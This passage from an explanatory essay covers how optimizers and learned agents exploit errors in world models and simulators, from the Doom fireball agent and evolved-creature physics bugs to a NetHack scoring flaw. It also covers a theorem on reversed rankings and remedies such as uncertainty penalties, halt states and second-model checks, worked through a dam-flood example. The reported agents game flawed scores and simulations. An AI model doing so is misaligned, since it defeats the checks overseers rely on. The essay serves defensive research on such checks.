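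| Schedules searched | Real value of the winner, normal errors | Real value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.05 |

With heavy-tailed errors, searching a hundred times as many schedules makes the result worse. The winning schedule in the larger search typically scores about 90 points, nearly all of which is error.

To test whether real scores behave like this, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, a model that predicts which answers people prefer, to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores were close to normal, and a search for texts with extreme scores found only small gains. These results suggest light tails, but they are for the scores, not the errors in them. Kwa and colleagues also say the theorem's assumption of independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

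There is more reason to worry about simulators, because a bug can make a few predictions absurd while leaving nearly all the others unaffected. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. A flood probability is bounded because it can't fall below zero, which limits the size of the error. But the dam's rule can still approve a dangerous schedule, because a bug that makes its simulated risk zero makes it look as safe as any schedule can be.

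### An agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case in a learned model comes from *World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a version of the video game *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. They trained a neural network on the recordings to predict the next moment of the game and whether the player dies. Then they trained an agent entirely inside that network and moved it to the real game. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

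In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing during some rounds. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber think the agent found these tricks partly because it could see the network's internal memory as well as its predictions, which made it easier to find movements that disrupted the simulation. The agent also entered situations unlike those in the recordings, and the network predicted these poorly.

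They then varied how much randomness the network added to its predictions, and trained a new agent at each setting:

| Randomness | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, slightly more than the two agents with nearly perfect simulated scores. Someone choosing among the five agents by simulated score would have picked the worst one.

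Exploitation explains the top row only in part. At that setting the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have had a near-perfect score. Comparing how often monsters fire in the model and in the game would have revealed the fault before any search began. The agent that put out fireballs is more worrying for a simulated check, because there the model did contain fireballs, and only unusual movements made them disappear.

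### Creatures that found bugs

Hand-built simulators have the same weakness. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from researchers who evolve virtual creatures and machines. Their programs make random changes to a population of designs, keep the ones that score best, and repeat the process.

In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, made of blocks, to swim. The simulator advanced in short time steps, using a simple approximation that worked well for ordinary movement. Some creatures twitched small body parts so fast that the approximation errors added up and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. In a later project by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so their lowest parts sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them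 out, which added energy that let the robots move by vibrating.

In 1997 Feldt evolved brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that penalized high forces. The search quickly found brakes with nearly perfect scores, because they applied forces too large for the computer to store and the recorded value rolled over to zero. In another project, physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the energy between carbon atoms, and the search placed every atom at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next search broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

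All these simulators were good enough for the designs their builders had in mind. They would have passed tests on ordinary swimming or landings, but the search moved away from ordinary designs because other designs scored higher.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds more recent examples. Researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The first hiders grabbed a wall and ran away with it forever, because the simulated world had no edge. After the researchers enclosed the world, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it over the hiders' fort, which worked because an agent could push itself along even when its feet weren't on the ground. The hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer wall at exactly the right angle.

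Another of their cases suggests that weak optimizers can miss flaws that stronger ones exploit. In the computer game NetHack, an agent had to fight its way down through a dungeon to a character called the Oracle. With a new method, the agent recorded an unprecedented 40% success rate, but it had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. While the agent hallucinated, nearby monsters kept changing their appearance, and the scoring program counted a success when one happened to look like the Oracle. The flaw was in the scoring, not in a model of the world. Earlier algorithms had run in the same environment without finding it, and the researchers suspect that theirs found it because it explored more thoroughly. If they are right, a simulator that worked well with a weaker planner may still contain errors that a stronger planner will find.

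Both works are collections of anecdotes, so they show that exploitation occurs in many kinds of simulator, but not how often. A surprisingly good score is a reason to investigate, but it isn't always the result of an exploit. Babak Hodjat's system once evolved solutions to a logic problem, and the solutions seemed to have too few rules to work. The team expected to find a bug, but there were few enough possible inputs to test them all, and every answer was correct.

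### Reinforcement learning in climate-economy models

Some researchers have run reinforcement learning inside integrated assessment models. Strnad and colleagues showed in 2019 that an agent can learn a policy in a small model of this kind. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023) both follow that work. In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (2024), Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz put several agents in one model to represent nations or other interests. Cooperating agents consistently found paths with lower emissions and a better economy, while agents with opposing goals rarely did.

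There seems to be no well-documented case of such an agent exploiting the climate model as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent exploited its game. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because such an exploit would be harder to detect. The *Doom* agent's exploit was revealed when the agent died in the real game, but nobody can try out the attractive emissions path that an agent would produce by exploiting a climate-economy model. Perhaps the nearest thing to an example came from ordinary optimization. The path to 750 parts per million looked acceptable in DICE largely because the damage function was so mild at temperatures for which it had no data. Whether that was an exploit depends on how much damage such warming would really do.

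When a fast model stands in for a simulator, it is possible to test whether an optimizer has exploited the fast model's errors. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces a climate simulator, CICERO-SCM, with a neural network that imitates it and runs about 1,000 times faster. The researchers trained the network on 20,000 emission paths, and its typical error in global temperature was less than 0.0004°C. In an experiment small enough to run with both, the agents arrived at the same policies. For larger experiments, the paper proposes replaying the agents' chosen emission paths in the original simulator. This is a sensible test because the average error was measured on paths in the data, and the agents may choose very different ones. However, it can't reveal whether the agents exploited errors in CICERO-SCM itself.

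### A theorem about reversed rankings

These cases raise the question of whether a good enough model would be safe to search. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical answer. In the paper's definition, a model is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that it ranks in the wrong order:

$J_{\text{model}}(\pi) > J_{\text{model}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi') > J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$

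Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The definition does not depend on how accurate the predicted rewards are, so the reservoir model that halves every flood risk would count as unexploitable.

The main theorem is that a model is exploitable if three conditions hold. The model and reality must both be non-trivial, meaning that each gives some policies higher values than others. They must not be equivalent, meaning that they rank some policies differently. And the set of policies must be rich, meaning that it contains some policy and all the slight variations on it, such as opening the gates with probability 71% instead of 70% when the lake is high.

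The proof relies on small changes to a policy. At any policy, one direction of change improves the model's score fastest, and one improves the real result fastest. If these directions differ, some small change improves one measure and worsens the other, so the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the directions coincide at every policy in a small region, the two rankings must agree everywhere because $J$ is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities. The model is then equivalent to reality. The theorem also holds among policies close to the best, so restricting the search to good policies doesn't avoid it.

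This is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests. When two rankings differ, they usually put some pair in opposite orders; otherwise, they differ only in ties. The theorem adds that when policies can vary continuously, no crude model can fail to distinguish some policies yet never put a worse one above a better one. Such a model would have been very useful for a safety check.

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that a search will find it or that the difference is large enough to matter. A model is exploitable by this definition even if the schedule it wrongly ranks higher causes only one more flood in a billion years. The proof also assumes finite numbers of situations and actions, whereas a lake's level varies continuously.

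### How it differs from reward hacking

Model exploitation resembles reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score that doesn't reflect what people wanted. The paper borrows its definition from work on reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues (2022). They compare two reward functions in one world, whereas model exploitation involves one reward function in two worlds. It would be reward hacking if a schedule emptied the lake because the dam's rule ignored the water supply. It would be model exploitation if the rule were right but a schedule passed because the model underestimated a storm.

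If a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would reverse the same ranking in the real world. But a wrong model can't reproduce every reversal that a wrong reward function causes. Suppose one reward function gives reward only for pressing a left button and another only for pressing a right button, whatever the situation. They rank the policies "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders. Errors about what happens next couldn't reverse the ranking, because what happens next doesn't affect the reward.

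Reward functions and models also differ when there are only a few candidate policies. For a finite list, under mild conditions, there is always a cruder reward function that never reverses the true ranking. The paper shows that this guarantee doesn't carry over to models. Its counterexample is a task with three policies that every possible model ranks correctly, so no cruder model exists. This gives someone comparing three schedules little reason to worry. The paper leaves open when a finite list is safe.

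### How far ahead a model can be trusted

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, the paper also examines when large ones are impossible. The answer depends on the simulation lemma, an older result that limits how far a policy's simulated value can be from its real one. Kearns and Singh published it in 2002, and Lobel and Parr proved the tightest version in 2024.

The model's error per step, $\delta$, is the largest difference between the probability that the model gives to any next event and the event's real probability, over all situations and actions. If $\delta$ is 1%, the model might give a flood tomorrow a probability of 2% when it is really 3%, but never a probability of 2% when it is really 4%. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. If each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the effective horizon is $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so a discount factor of 0.9 gives 10 steps. The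 lemma then says that

$|J_{\text{model}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \;\le\; h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$

The first term, $h$, is the highest total reward possible. The fraction is the total that remains if a mistake occurs with probability $\delta$ at each step and the first mistake eliminates all later rewards. For small errors, the limit is close to $h^2\delta$. It grows with the square of the horizon because a longer plan has more steps at which the prediction can go wrong and more reward to lose when it does.

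To exclude large reversals, the paper sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and counts a reversed pair only if the model prefers the wrong policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and reality prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. No such pair exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the most a single step can earn, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. An error of 1% per step allows a horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of about 100 steps would require an error of 0.01% per step, so looking roughly ten times as far ahead takes a model a hundred times as accurate. Within the safe horizon, the guarantee holds no matter how many policies the optimizer tries.

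The paper describes a case that reaches the formula's limit, so the formula can't be improved without further assumptions. In the dam example, suppose the gates have two settings and each dry day earns 1 point. One setting is perfectly safe. The other has a 1% chance each day of causing a flood, after which the town earns nothing more. The model swaps the two settings. With an effective horizon of 11 days, the safe setting is actually worth 11 points and the dangerous one 10, so the dangerous setting scores exactly 1 point higher in the model, and the model is wrong by exactly 1 point. At any longer horizon, both differences exceed the tolerance.

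The loss can be up to twice the tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the model rates two policies as equal, it could overrate one by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the other by $\varepsilon$. If the optimizer picks the overrated policy, the result could be $2\varepsilon$ worse in reality than the other policy would have given.

A tolerance of 1 point is also much too loose for the dam's real rule. With an effective horizon of 30 days, a flood can lower the score by at most 30 points, so a 1 in 1,000 risk of flooding lowers the expected score by at most 0.03 points. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.03 and $H$ to 30 gives a permitted error of about 1 in 29,000 per day, close to the 1 in 30,000 that came from discounting a proof for doubts about its model.

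Showing that a model is that accurate would be very hard, because $\delta$ is the worst error in any situation, including situations that have never occurred. Tests on records measure average errors, so they can't establish $\delta$. $\delta$ also makes no allowance for near misses. If the model predicts that the lake will hold exactly 60.01 million cubic metres and it holds 60.00 million, the model gave the real outcome a probability of zero. That makes $\delta$ equal to 1, and the safe horizon is only $1 + \varepsilon$ steps. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how quickly errors can add up than for certifying a model.

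### How a search could exploit the dam's spillway

A single wrong number is enough to cause all of this at the dam. Suppose the lake overflows at 100 million cubic metres, and above 90 million a spillway carries water around the town. The spillway carries 7 million cubic metres a day in the model but only 4 million in reality, because its channel narrows further down. The lake has been above 90 million only twice in 40 years, for a few hours each time, so the error has had no visible effect on the model's predictions.

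Suppose a storm brings 12 million cubic metres a day for four days, and the gates can release 5 million a day without flooding the town. If the lake starts the storm at 60 million, it rises to 88 million both in the model and in reality, and the spillway stays dry. If it starts at 90 million, the simulated lake stays at that level, because 5 million a day leaves through the gates and 7 million over the spillway. The real lake gains 3 million a day and overflows on the fourth day.

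The operator asks for the schedule that generates the most electricity while meeting the flood rule. A fuller lake generates more power from the same water, so the most productive schedules keep the lake high. Suppose the model estimates flood risk correctly for 199 of 200 candidates, and the remaining one holds the lake near 90 million in the middle of the month and lowers it by day 30. Such a storm has a 1 in 50 chance of arriving while the lake is full, so this candidate's real flood risk is at least 2%, twenty times the limit. Its simulated risk is only 0.05%.

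An engineer who picked a candidate at random would have a 0.5% chance of getting a dangerous one. A search through 1,000 candidates has a 99% chance of including at least one dangerous candidate, and if it does, it will select one because those generate the most electricity. This can happen even if neither the software nor the AI that wrote the candidates has any information about the spillway.

More rollouts would only confirm the 0.05%. The comparison with the manual rule would also pass, because the operator computes it with the same spillway model.

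Even without knowing how much the spillway really carries, the operator can tell from the schedule that the simulated flood risk depends on a part of the model that the records hardly test. The schedule keeps the lake near 90 million for about two weeks, but the records contain only a few hours above that level.

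## Limiting what the search can gain from model errors

The search picks the schedule that keeps the lake near 90 million cubic metres because the model is wrong about the spillway. Researchers in reinforcement learning have several methods to stop a search from picking plans because of such errors. They developed most of these methods for agents that repeat a task thousands of times and can fail without serious consequences, such as simulated robots learning to walk. A plan for a dam may run only once, so a method that works for the robots may be no use to the operator.

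### Keeping rollouts short

Errors add up as a rollout gets longer, which is why the safe-horizon formula allows so few steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which trains the policy on many short simulated fragments rather than simulating whole tasks. Each fragment starts from a situation the agent has really been in and runs for a few steps.

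On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best results came from lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 as training went on. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, while 200-step rollouts did worse and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. The trained policy's results in the model closely tracked its results in the real task, so it probably wasn't exploiting the model's errors. On a robot that was harder to control, MBPO matched in 300,000 steps of the real task what a leading method without a model achieved in 3 million.

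Janner and colleagues' first theoretical guarantee is strongest with rollouts of zero steps, which means not using the model at all. It assumes that predictions get much worse as soon as the policy changes. When they measured this, predictions worsened less than assumed, especially with more training data, and the revised calculation favored short rollouts. The case for short rollouts therefore depends on measurements in particular tasks.

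Short rollouts from real situations are still standard enough that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches them. But in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) routinely simulate 64 to 512 steps. They do this because a short rollout has to end with an estimate of all the reward still to come, which comes from another learned function whose errors the policy can also exploit. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, that estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but only 8% after 250. To limit model errors in long rollouts, Ni and colleagues cut each one off where the model becomes too uncertain. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) had already adapted MBPO's rollouts in a similar way.

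This remedy mostly fails for a single plan, because the simulation has to cover the time the plan takes to do harm. If a full lake becomes dangerous in the third week, a five-day simulation from today ends too early to show it. The operator could start short simulations from recorded days that resemble the later part of the schedule, but the records contain no day when the lake started at 90 million and stayed there. The operator can at least treat that gap as a warning.

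### Penalties for uncertainty

In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. This is close to the position of someone who has to check a plan before it runs. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, keep the search honest by lowering the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the model's error there, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalized score can't exceed the policy's real expected score. So if a plan's penalized score clears the threshold, its real expected score does too.

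The $\lambda$ required can be very large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the same discount of 0.99, it has to be 99. The penalty for an error of one percentage point in the probability of what happens next then cancels nearly a full step's reward.

Nobody has an estimate $u$ that is certain to cover the true error, so Yu and colleagues substitute one from an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same task separately. Each network predicts the next situation and a margin of error, and $u$ is the largest of these margins. Yu and colleagues say this "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they set $\lambda$ by hand.

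Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a hard stop instead. They train four networks on the same data, with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. Disagreement is the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert$

If the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold, the rollout moves to an extra state called HALT and stays there, receiving a large negative reward at every step. For example, suppose four models of the lake predict 61, 62, 62 and 70 million cubic metres for tomorrow. The highest and lowest differ by 9 million, so with a threshold of 5 million the rollout enters HALT, and later predictions can't improve the schedule's score.

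Without the halt state, policies for three of four simulated robots often improved at first but then got worse in the real task after a few hundred rounds of optimization. With the halt state, they improved steadily, and the simulated score never rose much above the real one. A safety check needs simulated scores that don't greatly exceed real ones, but tests on four simulated robots are limited evidence that a halt state provides this.

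Yu and colleagues' penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 standard datasets compared with the same algorithm without it. It also helped a robot learn to jump from recordings of running, and the robot scored more than twice as high as the best recorded attempt. On the twelfth dataset, which included expert hopping, the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24, on a scale where an expert gets 100. Simply imitating the recordings scored 112 on that dataset, and Kidambi and colleagues' method scored 109.

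Both ideas are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the penalty to real robots, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout when it enters a region where the model is unreliable.

This remedy carries over to a single plan better than the others, since it needs neither new data nor a second attempt. The hard stop is the better version for a safety check. A finite penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground. Yu and colleagues see this as an advantage, but an irreversible plan can do all its damage in one such step. A large enough gain elsewhere, such as two weeks of extra electricity, can also outweigh the penalty.

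### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

Networks disagree where the data don't determine the answer and each network happens to learn a different one. If the data point to a wrong answer, all the networks will learn it.

The dam's spillway could cause this. Suppose that in the few hours when the lake was above 90 million, the water had not yet backed up from the narrow part of the channel, so it was still flowing out at 7 million a day. Four networks trained on those hours would all predict 7 million, and their disagreement would be close to zero. An ensemble of hand-built models would do no better if the modeller varied the rainfall and soil but used the same spillway figure in each.

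Another weakness of Yu and colleagues' measure is that it depends on the uncertainty each network estimates for its own predictions. It can be large for something random but well understood, like the throw of a die, and small where a network's prediction is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

Disagreement between networks can still help identify bad plans. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tests a robot controller that plans in a learned model, using a simulated running dog. Episodes in which five networks disagreed more about future reward had much lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.80. Disagreement was less closely related to the actual error in the estimates, with a correlation of only 0.46. These results support rejecting or investigating a plan when disagreement is high, but they give little reason to approve one because disagreement is low.

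### What caution costs

A penalty for uncertainty also counts against good plans that are unfamiliar. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. One pays out half the time, and the records contain nothing about the other. Their ensemble's uncertainty is about ten times as high for the unknown machine, so a large enough penalty makes the agent choose the familiar one forever, even if the other pays far more.

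An alternative is to train the agent across the whole range of models that fit the data, without a penalty. The agent learns to try an unfamiliar option briefly and go back if the results are poor. Across 33 datasets, this did about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven. Its advantage was clearest where the recorded behaviour was poor. But the benefit comes from trying things and changing course, which an irreversible plan doesn't allow.

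Caution can also be harmful when existing practice is good. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that the penalty method often fails to reach expert performance even when the data include expert decisions. In medicine, a method meant to be cautious can therefore produce a worse treatment plan than the doctor's own.

In *Beyond Conservatism*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a cautious policy also leaves the model's errors uncorrected over the longer term, because it avoids the situations in which the model is uncertain and so never collects the data that would correct them. They add a second policy, an explorer, that takes over for 150 of every 500 steps during training. It looks for situations that the model predicts poorly but from which the main policy should be able to recover. Adding the explorer improved results across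 tasks in walking, navigation and handling objects.

The dam's operator could do something similar. In a dry week with no storm in the forecast, they could raise the lake to 91 million, measure the flow over the spillway for a few days and lower the lake again. Before any schedule depended on it, they would learn that the spillway carries 4 million a day. This works because the operator can reverse the test. It wouldn't work for a decision like adopting a new currency, which a government can't try for a few days and then undo.

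### Repairing the model with human judgments

If real trials are too dangerous, people may still be able to spot the model's mistakes. In the method of Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, a person compares two simulated events and picks the more realistic one. Training then adjusts the model to make events like the chosen one more probable. If the model assigns the two events log-probabilities $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, the assumed chance that the person picks A is

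$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\ell_B - \ell_A}}$

The method asks most of its questions about situations in which an ensemble of three networks disagrees.

The judges have to rate how realistic each simulated run is, not how well the agent does in it. Suppose the agent reaches the exit of a maze in seven steps in one run, and in three steps in another by passing through a wall. A person asked which run went better may well choose the second. That answer would train the model to let agents through walls, which is the error the method is supposed to remove.

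Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the method on models of small mazes, using 1,600 comparisons for each. The table gives the share of moves whose result the model predicted correctly.

| Maze size | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | Questions where the model is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10×10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15×15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
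| 20×20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Choosing the questions well clearly helped. However, the answers came from a program that knew the true maze and never made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with people. Each comparison also carries little information. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to learn what it could learn from 1,000 real moves.

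The accuracy figures also don't show whether a planner would stop exploiting the model's errors. A 10×10 maze has up to 400 combinations of square and move, so an error rate of 2.8% could leave about 11 wrong. A program that searches for the shortest route can exploit just one of these errors if it allows a move through a wall.

The operator can repair the model before any plan is carried out, but only if the judges can see what is wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues target obvious errors, such as objects that pass through walls, and explicitly exclude subtler physics such as fluid flow. Nobody could tell from watching a simulation whether the spillway should carry 4 million or 7 million. After a repair, the operator must also rerun the search, and the new winning plan may depend on a different error.

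### Replanning after every step

Many robot controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first, observe the result and plan again. Spieler and Behnke's controller works this way. At each step it takes five candidate action sequences from a trained policy, adjusts each slightly in the direction that raises its predicted score, and carries out the first action of the best sequence.

In a task where a controller had to swing up a two-part pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over three training runs. The researchers think this is probably because the controller plans only a short way ahead and replanning helps correct for the model's errors. The evidence is thin, since it covers one task and includes no comparison with a controller that doesn't replan.

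Replanning corrects the starting point of each prediction but doesn't change the model. At the dam, the operator could measure the lake every morning and compute a new schedule, but it would still keep the lake near 90 million. Suppose the forecast gives two days' warning of the four-day storm. With an ordinary inflow of 2 million a day, the operator could lower the lake to 84 million, enough to prevent an overflow. But in the model the spillway can handle the storm, so the new schedule doesn't lower the lake.

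On the first day of the storm, the lake rises to 93 million instead of staying at 90 million. The operator now knows that the model is wrong, but the gates are already releasing as much water as the town can take, and the lake is heading for 102 million. The operator can only choose between a small flood now and an overflow later. Replanning helps when errors become visible in time to act on them, which an irreversible plan may not allow.

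### Searching less hard

A weaker search finds fewer of the model's errors. Spieler and Behnke's controller calls its model 15 times per step, compared with 9,216 for the standard search it replaced. When a good policy supplied the candidates, the lighter search raised the average score by about 20%. Looking further ahead or optimizing for longer worsened the results in some tasks, and Spieler and Behnke think model errors may be the cause.

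The result was different when the candidates came from a weaker policy. On one set of tasks, the heavy search then averaged 657 and the light one 433. Searching less is therefore useful mainly for making small improvements to a plan that is already decent.

Another option is to keep the search close to what people or machines have done before. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in systems that search heavily. The search tends to select actions that are rare in the data because the learned estimates of future reward are too high for some of them, and further training then reinforces those estimates. The paper's method penalizes distance from the policy that produced the data. It reduced drift away from that policy and matched or beat competing methods on 121 tasks.

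Neither approach needs new data, so both can be used for a single plan. In the spillway example, cutting the search from 1,000 candidates to ten lowers the chance of selecting a dangerous schedule from 99% to about 5%. Picking at random from all the schedules that pass lowers it to 0.5%. Either way, the chosen schedule generates less electricity. The operator also can't calculate any of these percentages without knowing how common the dangerous schedules are.

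### Scoring the winner in a second model

The operator can also search as extensively as they like using one model, then score the best-scoring plan again in a second model that the search never used. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second model's errors are no more likely to favor that plan than any other.

In the earlier search over 1,000 plans, the least accurate model scored its winner at 7.2, although the plan was worth only 1.4. A second model with equally large but independent errors would score that plan at 1.4 on average, though a single score would typically be off by about 2. If the two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the second model overrates the winner by $\rho$ times as much as the first does. With a correlation of 0.5, it would score the plan at about 4.3.

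Wang and colleagues' warning about shared data therefore also applies here, for example if both modelling teams take the spillway's capacity from the same documents.

This remedy also suits a single plan, because it needs no real trials. Its main burden is building a second model, but it also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If an AI may revise and resubmit a plan until the second model passes it, the search can gain from that model's errors too. The operator should limit the number of submissions and not tell the AI why a plan failed.

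### A halt rule and a second model at the dam

The simplest halt rule for the dam would end a rollout and count it as a flood whenever the lake goes above 90 million, because the records hardly cover that range. Any schedule that keeps the lake near that level would almost certainly fail. But the lake has gone above 90 million twice in 40 years, or about once in 240 months. That is more often than the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the rule would also reject the way people have always run the dam.

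Because the model is hand-built, the operator can use a milder version, which assumes that the spillway carries nothing. Under this assumption, a lake that starts the four-day storm at 90 million gains 7 million a day and overflows on the second day, so the dangerous schedule fails with a flood risk of at least 2%. A lake that starts at 60 million peaks at 88 million and is still safe. This version also has a drawback, since it predicts an overflow whenever the lake starts the storm above 72 million, although the real spillway can handle anything up to about 85 million.

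For the second model, the operator could hire engineers to survey the spillway channel and build their own simulation. If they measure the narrow part, their model will use a capacity of 4 million a day, and the schedule will fail. If they take the figure of 7 million from the original design documents, the schedule will pass again, with a risk of 0.05%. The halt rule catches the error in either case because it doesn't rely on any figure for the spillway.

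The second model can catch errors that the halt rule misses. A schedule that keeps the lake at 60 million looks familiar, because the records contain many such days. But if the first model leaves out snowmelt, a warm storm could bring far more water than that model predicts, and only a model that includes snow would show the danger.

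## Covering rare disasters

The dam's limit of 1 in 1,000 per month corresponds to a flood about once in 83 years, but the records cover only 40 years. They mostly describe ordinary days, which hardly affect whether a schedule passes, and contain the least data on the storms that should decide it.

Rare events can also account for most of the expected harm. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a schedule carries these risks each month:

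| Event | Chance | Damage | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow flood | 1 in 2,000 | $20 million | $10,000 |
| Deep flood | 1 in 10,000 | $500 million | $50,000 |
| Dam overflows and collapses | 1 in 100,000 | $20 billion | $200,000 |

The schedule passes the flood rule, since the chances add up to about 0.06%. But more than three-quarters of the expected cost comes from a collapse, which has never happened there. If a collapse is three times as likely as the model predicts, the expected cost rises from $260,000 to $660,000. Underestimating the chance of shallow floods by the same factor would add only $20,000.

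### Fat and thin tails

To estimate the chance of something that has never happened, modellers usually fit a curve to ordinary outcomes and extend it. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of extreme values falls exponentially or faster as they get larger. In a fat-tailed one, such as the Pareto, it falls only as a power of their size, so each doubling in size divides the probability by the same factor. Heavy-tailed model errors can ruin a search for the same reason, but here the outcomes themselves are heavy-tailed.

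Weitzman illustrates the difference with climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. He chose a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution that agree at 3°C and 4.5°C:

| Climate sensitivity of at least | 3°C | 4.5°C | 6°C | 10°C | 12°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tail (Pareto) | 50% | 15% | 6% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Thin tail (normal) | 50% | 15% | 2% | 0.00007% | 0.00000003% |

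At 10°C, the fat-tailed probability is 20,000 times the thin-tailed one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed its range, so 15% is probably too high for 4.5°C, but the contrast between the rows doesn't depend on that figure. Data can't easily settle which row is right, because rejecting the fat tail with 95% confidence would require observing about 210 planets and finding none with a sensitivity of 10°C or more.

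The choice of tail can change how much a plan is worth. Suppose a plan would hold greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide instead of 700. With the fat tail, Weitzman's figures imply that the plan cuts the chance of at least 10°C of warming from 3.2% to 0.8%. With the thin tail, that chance is only 0.1% without the plan, so the plan can reduce it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

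Someone who can't decide between the two distributions should lean towards the fat-tailed one. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the probability of a sensitivity of 10°C or more is 0.7%, which is half the fat-tailed figure but 10,000 times the thin-tailed one.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that learning from limited data tends to produce fat tails, so they are not just one option among several. He combined this with people's aversion to risk in what he called the dismal theorem.

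The dam example shows the effect of limited data. Suppose the highest inflow of each year is normally distributed around a known mean. If the operator also knows the standard deviation, the chance of a year at least five standard deviations above the mean is 1 in 3.5 million. In practice, the operator has to estimate the standard deviation from the records, and the true value may be larger. Averaging over its possible values turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail. With 40 years of records and no other knowledge of the spread, the chance of a year at least five estimated standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 170,000. With ten years of records, it is about 1 in 3,700. More data make the tail thinner, but it stays fat for any finite number of observations.

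Weitzman applies this to future consumption $C$, measured after climate damage and relative to today's level. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have little. The usual formula puts its value at $C^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. With $\eta = 2$, if consumption falls to 1% of today's level, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much as it is now.

The theorem multiplies these values by their probabilities. With $y = \ln C$, the amount of present consumption that people would give up for one guaranteed unit in the future is

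$E[M] = \beta \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$

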